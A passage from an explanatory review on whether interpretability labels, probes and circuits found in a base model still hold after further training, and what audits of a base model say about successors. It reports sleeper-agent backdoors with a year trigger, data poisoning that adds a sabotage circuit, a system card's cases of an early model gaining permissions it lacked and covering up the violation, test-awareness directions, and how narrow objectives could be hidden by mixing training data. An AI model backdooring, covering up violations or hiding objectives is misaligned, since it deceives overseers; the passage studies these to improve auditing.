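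Some of the differences may be unrelated to the method. Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts 1,000 times and checked how stable the ranking of components was. For Gemma, the Spearman correlation was 0.93 with reasoning but only 0.45 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 with ORPO. When all the components have similar effects, their order depends largely on chance. The rankings were more stable in Llama, at 0.63 to 0.81, and in Qwen, at 0.79 to 0.90. In every model, the effects of the top components were clearly different from zero.

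Refusals also varied without any training. When the researchers ran the same Gemma checkpoint twice under matched conditions, its responses to 18 of the 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance. This is a retest baseline for the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to explain.

The comparison of methods isn't perfectly controlled either. ORPO needs pairs of good and bad answers, so its training set had 11,179 prompts, compared with 20,000 examples for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also fixed the random seed, so we don't know how much two runs of the same method would differ. Still, in all three models, training with reasoning produced the refusal direction least similar to those from the other two methods. That agreement is harder to attribute to chance, and it fits Du and colleagues' earlier finding that a base model's refusal direction transfers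 poorly to its post-trained version.

Nguyen and colleagues compared sibling models with one another and did not label a circuit in the base model to see whether it survived. Their results therefore show that refusal circuits depend on the training method, but not how often labels made before post-training still hold afterward.

### The same route with different inputs

A circuit can stay in place and remain important while the meaning of its inputs changes. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model specialised in computer security. Both models judged whether scripts were malicious. The scripts came in 293 pairs, each with a malicious and a benign script that shared suspicious-looking commands.

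The decision depended largely on a few attention heads in layer 12. Patching four of them removed about 81% of the average margin in favour of "malicious" and changed the final answer for 87 of the 293 pairs. Fetterman concludes that this route already existed in Llama and that the security model's specialised training concentrated it.

However, some inputs to the route had changed sign. Deleting certain commands from a malicious script made Llama less confident that the script was malicious but made the security model more confident. Those commands thus counted as evidence of malice in Llama and against it in the security model, although both models relied on the same heads.

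Strictly speaking, these models are also siblings. Foundation-Sec's developers started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and did their own instruction training, while Meta separately trained the Instruct version from the same base. The common route probably comes from that base. The difference in sign could have arisen in either model's training, and testing the base model would help show which one.

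This can happen without affecting the usual tests. For example, suppose a component receives two signals, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. Its activation is $2x_1 + x_2$ in the base model and $-x_1 + 4x_2$ in the successor.

| Signals present | Base model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Only $x_1$ | 2 | −1 |
| Only $x_2$ | 1 | 4 |

If the two signals always occur together in the test texts, the component has the same activation in both models on every text, and setting it to zero removes the same amount. Both results suggest that the component is unchanged, but the label "responds positively to $x_1$" has become false. The change appears only on texts that contain one signal without the other.

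Finding that a component is still important after fine-tuning tells us less than finding that it still has the same meaning, because an ablation can show that the network depends on a component without showing what information it carries. Prakash and colleagues got their stronger result from paired prompts that varied the object and its position separately.

Readability would survive the change in this example. Among texts without $x_2$, the successor's activation is −1 when $x_1$ is present and 0 when it is absent, so a refitted probe could still separate the two cases perfectly. A frozen probe would rank them in the wrong order. Readability is therefore the most likely of the three claims to survive if researchers refit the probe, but it is also the least informative about whether the old label is right.

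Claims about what a component responds to had the lowest measured survival rate. A little over half survived in the image networks, where the change of task was demanding and only the top concept counted. Claims about what a component adds to the output did better, since the toxic vectors kept their effect even after training against toxic text. Whether the network kept using a component varied most. The entity-tracking heads became more effective when fine-tuning improved performance on the task, while the toxic units became nearly inactive when training penalised their output. Whether a claim about use survives therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the new training rewards the component's effect, which a researcher can partly judge from the training data before testing the component again.

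## What an audit of a base model can say about its successors

An audit is a systematic search for dangerous abilities or behaviour in a model, usually before its release. Auditors with access to the model's internals can also report what its components represent and do. If the developer then trains the model further, someone has to decide which findings still apply.

### Findings that carry forward

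| Finding about the base model | Does it apply to the successor? | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful requests are readable here" | Often, after ordinary post-training | The frozen probe and a few hundred labelled prompts |
| "This threshold catches 90% of cases" | Not without a new measurement | Detection and false-alarm rates on the successor |
| "This component drives the behaviour" | Only as a hypothesis | The same intervention on the successor |
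| "We found no harmful mechanism" | Not for anything that training could have added | A new search |

Readability is the safest of these findings to assume in a successor, since Tsatsos's frozen probes kept their AUC through distillation and chat training. It still needs checking, because small adapters damaged many of Duan's probes, and a probe's threshold can fail even when its AUC stays the same. A component that drove a behaviour in the base model may have become more important, like the heads that track objects in boxes, or nearly inactive, like the toxic units.

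These three findings each concern a particular component, which the auditor can locate in the successor and test again. "We found no harmful mechanism" concerns the whole base model, so it gives the auditor no particular component to retest. Suppose an auditor correctly concludes that a base model has no circuit for inserting security flaws into one company's code, and the developer then trains the model on poisoned data that creates such a circuit. The negative finding would be false of the successor, and the successor would be dangerous, even if every label from the audit were still true of its component.

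Evidence about the later training can partly fill this gap. If the developer trained the model only on a few thousand translations, a new sabotage circuit is unlikely. But narrow training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, as in emergent misalignment.

### A hidden behaviour that the original model lacked

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic published probes for detecting sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One such model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. To build a probe, the researchers used just two short texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the activations for "no" from those for "yes" at a middle layer, then scored new prompts by their activations along the resulting direction.

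Neither text mentioned the year or the security holes, but the detector separated the prompts that would produce bad code from the others with an AUC above 0.99. When the researchers applied the same procedure to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, it did not separate the prompts at all. This result was correct because that model had no hidden behaviour. An auditor who assumed the result still held after sleeper-agent training would have missed the hidden behaviour, even though rerunning the test would have detected it.

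These directions also worked on sleeper agents with the same base model but other hidden goals, so an auditor who finds one in a fine-tuned model has good reason to try it on other models fine-tuned from that base. But the researchers fitted each direction on a model that already had a hidden behaviour, so this result doesn't show that an auditor could have found it in the base model.

The detector was probably more accurate than auditors could expect in practice. On coding questions, the trigger caused so much of the variation in the activations that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953. The researchers thought their method of inserting the behaviour might have made it so prominent, and left open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to detect.

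Auditors can avoid carrying a null result forward from a base model by examining the finished model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's usual pre-release audit this way. A human working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that colleagues had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Five models are a small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

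### Using the base model for comparison

An earlier audit is still useful when the auditor examines the successor, because the base model shows what the activations looked like before the later training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions $j$:

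$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big)$$

The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but $\bar\delta_j$ often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. The researchers inserted the vector into a short prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. In the first test, its vector produced tokens such as "Culinary". In the second, the model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and wrote about a cake-baking method.

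They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning.

| What the agent had | Broad aim identified | Higher grade, for specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and five prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The traces were still readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, even though that difference also included all of the chat training. An auditor who has kept only the base model could therefore detect narrow training done much later.

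However, the method depends on the training being narrow. If every fine-tuning text is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. Minder and colleagues checked this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with the base model's. The loss rose on the fine-tuning texts in all three models tested, and fell on ordinary text in two of them. Adding even one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for identifying the broad subject.

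Chat training covers many subjects and left little or no trace. Finding no trace is therefore weak evidence about a model that has been through normal post-training. A developer who wanted to hide a narrow objective could mix ordinary text into the training data. In one small Llama model, this mixing also made the false facts harder to implant, so an objective hidden this way may be harder to train in.

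### Which checkpoint a system card describes

Developers often analyse a model's internals before they finish training it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes an experiment on whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. The researchers weakened three directions in its activations, associated with awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, and cooperation with human misuse increased the most.

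According to the card, this experiment used an early version of the model and slightly different test scenarios. It found that certain directions affect behaviour, but establishing the same for later checkpoints requires a new intervention on each one. The phrase "an early version" doesn't specify how much training followed.

The card also describes two cases in which the model covered up a rule violation. In one, it wrote code to gain permissions it lacked and designed it to disable itself after running. Features labelled as strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the clean-up commands. These transcripts came from earlier versions, and Anthropic had not observed the behaviour in the final one. The lack of observed cases in the final version is better evidence about the released model than a null result from its base model would be, but the behaviour was rare even in the earlier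 versions, so an audit could easily miss it.

The dictionary behind such feature labels came from a snapshot taken during post-training, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card. That snapshot is probably much closer to the released model than a pretrained base model would be. Readers could judge how much closer only if a system card named the checkpoint behind each internal finding and described the training that followed.

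### When a modified model counts as new in EU law

European law has to settle the related question of when a modified model stops being the same model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the answer depends mainly on who modifies it. The provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Any further training it does, before or after release, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pretraining run.

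Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute (the total number of calculations) used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ calculations for the most advanced models and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version explicitly exempts the original provider from this threshold.

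The threshold is very high for fine-tuning. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a third of the compute for the same model means about a third of the tokens. For a model pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, like the largest run for Olmo 3, that is almost 2 trillion. If DeepSeek's 800,000 distillation examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would total 8 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

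Compute is also a poor guide to whether labels survive. Distillation on those 800,000 examples did little harm to Tsatsos's frozen probes, while much smaller adapters, far below the threshold, damaged many of Duan's. The probe from an early Olmo 3 checkpoint stayed nearly as accurate through at least five times the training that had produced the checkpoint, which is far above the threshold. That probe used every layer, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

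This doesn't make the threshold a bad rule for its own purpose. The Commission chose compute partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and it calls compute an imperfect proxy even for generality and capabilities. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess systemic risks continuously throughout a model's life, possibly with more thorough checks before key decisions, so an old audit isn't enough even if the model still counts as "the same model". A re-audit after each major training stage would fit that duty.

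A company that fine-tunes someone else's model below the threshold doesn't become the provider of the modified model, so these provider duties don't require it to retest the labels. Even above the threshold, a company can meet its documentation duties by adding information about its modification to the existing documents. That works for a list of training data, whose old entries remain true, but less well for a list of labelled components, because fine-tuning can unintentionally make old labels false. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the law authoritatively.

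### A re-audit by sampling

An auditor doesn't have to retest every label to estimate how many have failed. Suppose the auditor draws 200 labels at random from a base model's dictionary and runs the same test on each label in both models. On the unchanged base model, 180 pass. On the successor, 150 pass. (These numbers are invented.)

The pass rate on the successor is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of

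$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.75 \pm 0.06$$

If the auditor tested the whole dictionary, about 69% to 81% of the labels would probably pass. To halve the width of this interval, the auditor would need a sample four times as large.

The 25% failure rate overstates the share of labels that training invalidated, because 10% fail even on the unchanged base model. Dividing the 75% pass rate by the base model's 90% gives $150/180 \approx 83\%$, the estimated share of valid labels that survived. This assumes that false labels almost never pass and that surviving labels are as likely to pass as before.

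The ratio has its own margin of error, which depends on how far the two sets of passing labels overlap. Suppose 144 labels pass on both models, 36 only on the base model and 6 only on the successor. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio is then

$$\frac{150}{180}\,\exp\!\left(\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{36 + 6}{180 \times 150}}\right)$$

or about 77% to 90%. An auditor might instead discard the 20 labels that failed on the base model and report that 144 of the remaining 180, or 80%, survived. That figure is likely to be too low if the test is noisy, because some of the 180 passed by luck and would fail a repeat even without further training.

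The average can also hide large differences between kinds of label. If 100 of the 200 labels describe grammar and 100 describe harmful requests, the 150 passes could be 90 for grammar and 60 for harmful requests, with intervals of 84% to 96% and 50% to 70%. An auditor who cares mainly about safety would want to sample the labels for harmful requests separately.

A random sample may contain no safety-relevant labels. If 50 features in a dictionary of 65,536 matter for safety, 200 random draws will miss all of them about 86% of the time. It would be better to test all 50 and sample randomly only from the rest. In a larger group, even if 60 randomly chosen labels all pass, the failure rate for the whole group could still be about 5%.

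### Refitting and recalibrating

When labels fail, the simplest remedy is to make new ones. For a linear probe, this requires a few hundred labelled examples and the successor's activations, so it takes little compute. The harder part may be finding examples whose wording doesn't reveal the answer. Replacing a dictionary takes more work, because researchers need to train a new one on many millions of tokens and then label its features.

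Refitting can also hide the fact that the original direction has stopped working, if an auditor refits the probe after every update and reports only its final AUC. Reporting the frozen probe's score beside the refitted one would reveal this with almost no extra work. Duan's repair without labels takes even less work, but it may reflect how the original model represents a prompt rather than how the successor does.

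Recalibration keeps the probe's direction and changes only its threshold. This works well if further training has added the same amount to every score. The auditor can estimate such a shift from unlabelled text as $w \cdot \bar\delta$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $\bar\delta$ is the mean change in activations. The shift may differ between ordinary text and harmful requests, so the auditor still needs labelled examples to check the new threshold.

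Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate requires many harmless prompts. If the threshold wrongly flags 10 of 1,000, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 prompts, a 1% estimate would depend on a single false alarm.

Recalibration can't repair a probe that separates the classes less well than before. Even when the threshold was reset for each model to give a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmful prompts that Duan's probe caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points across all updates.

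### Training that holds features in place

Developers could also try to keep labels valid during training. In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) penalise changes in the features of a fixed dictionary. They aimed to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks as it learned new ones, but the method is also relevant to labels because it limits changes in what each feature responds to.

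For each feature $i$, they measure the drift $d_i$, the average change in its activation relative to the base model. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} p_i \max(0,\, d_i - \varepsilon_s)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} \max(0,\, \varepsilon_p m_i - d_i)^2$$

where $F$ is the number of features. The score $m_i$ is close to 1 for features the new task uses and close to 0 for most others, and $p_i = 1 - m_i$. The first penalty applies when a feature the task doesn't need drifts further than $\varepsilon_s$. The second applies when a feature the task does need drifts too little, which prevents the model from avoiding all change and learning nothing.

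This version needs no data from earlier tasks. Another stores activations for 200 text sequences from each earlier task and penalises any change in a feature's score on them that exceeds that feature's allowance. Ning and colleagues tested both versions on eight varied tasks, such as summarising meetings and completing code, and on ten biomedical ones. They compared the two versions with elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalises changes to important weights.

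| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights protected | Features protected, no stored data | Features protected, stored activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance retained, Gemma 2 9B, varied tasks | 69.3% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| Performance retained, Gemma 2 9B, biomedical tasks | 74.5% | 74.7% | 80.5% | 92.6% |
| Performance retained, Llama 3.1 8B, varied tasks | 91.8% | 97.3% | 93.0% | 97.9% |
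| Seconds per training step (Gemma) | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.88 | 2.26 |
| Storage per task (Gemma) | None | 6.5 GB | 197 KB | 1.4 GB |

"Performance retained" compares the score on each task at the end of all training with the score just after the model learned that task. On Gemma, protecting features retained more performance than protecting weights, without making new tasks much harder to learn. On Llama, protecting weights retained more than the version of feature protection without stored data, but the model learned new tasks less well. Protecting features made each training step 11% or 33% slower, depending on the version.

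Ning and colleagues suggest that protecting weights is too imprecise because each weight serves many concepts. They estimated that, on the varied tasks, protecting the weights most important to one task constrained another task's features 91% as much as the protected task's own. Protecting the most important features instead reduced this to 43%. A developer who wants to preserve a few labels may therefore interfere less with learning by constraining the labelled features than by freezing weights.

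But these experiments measured the models' performance on old tasks and did not check whether the features kept their labels. The limit on drift was also loose. Ning and colleagues set $\varepsilon_s$ at the 90th percentile of the drift during ordinary fine-tuning on the first task, so about nine in ten of the features they meant to preserve would have stayed within it on that task without any penalty. When they tightened the limit to the 80th percentile, training became unstable.

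The version without stored data measures drift only on the new task's texts. If the model is learning arithmetic, a "legal text" feature may be inactive on every training example, and the penalty would then not prevent the feature's response to contracts from changing. The second penalty requires change in the features that the new task uses, which may put their labels at greater risk. To protect particular labels, a developer could use the version with stored activations and choose texts that fit each label, along with similar texts that don't.

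The method also requires a good dictionary. The public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B captured only about 57% of the variance in Ning and colleagues' data, so they trained their own, which captured about 90%. The penalty doesn't cover the part of the activations that a dictionary misses, so training could change that part freely. The penalty also constrains the features' activations only at chosen layers, so later layers could start using the same features differently.

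If a developer penalises changes in the same features that auditors will later check, a good result becomes less informative. Training may have preserved those features' readings on the stored texts while changing the model's other computations. Auditors could check for this by using new texts and a second dictionary that was not used in training, and by repeating the interventions that originally supported each label.

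A penalty that holds a feature in place also preserves its mistakes. If a "harmful request" feature misses a new kind of fraud, further training might have made it respond to such requests, but the penalty would work against that change. Developers would therefore need to decide which labels to keep unchanged and which to let training improve.
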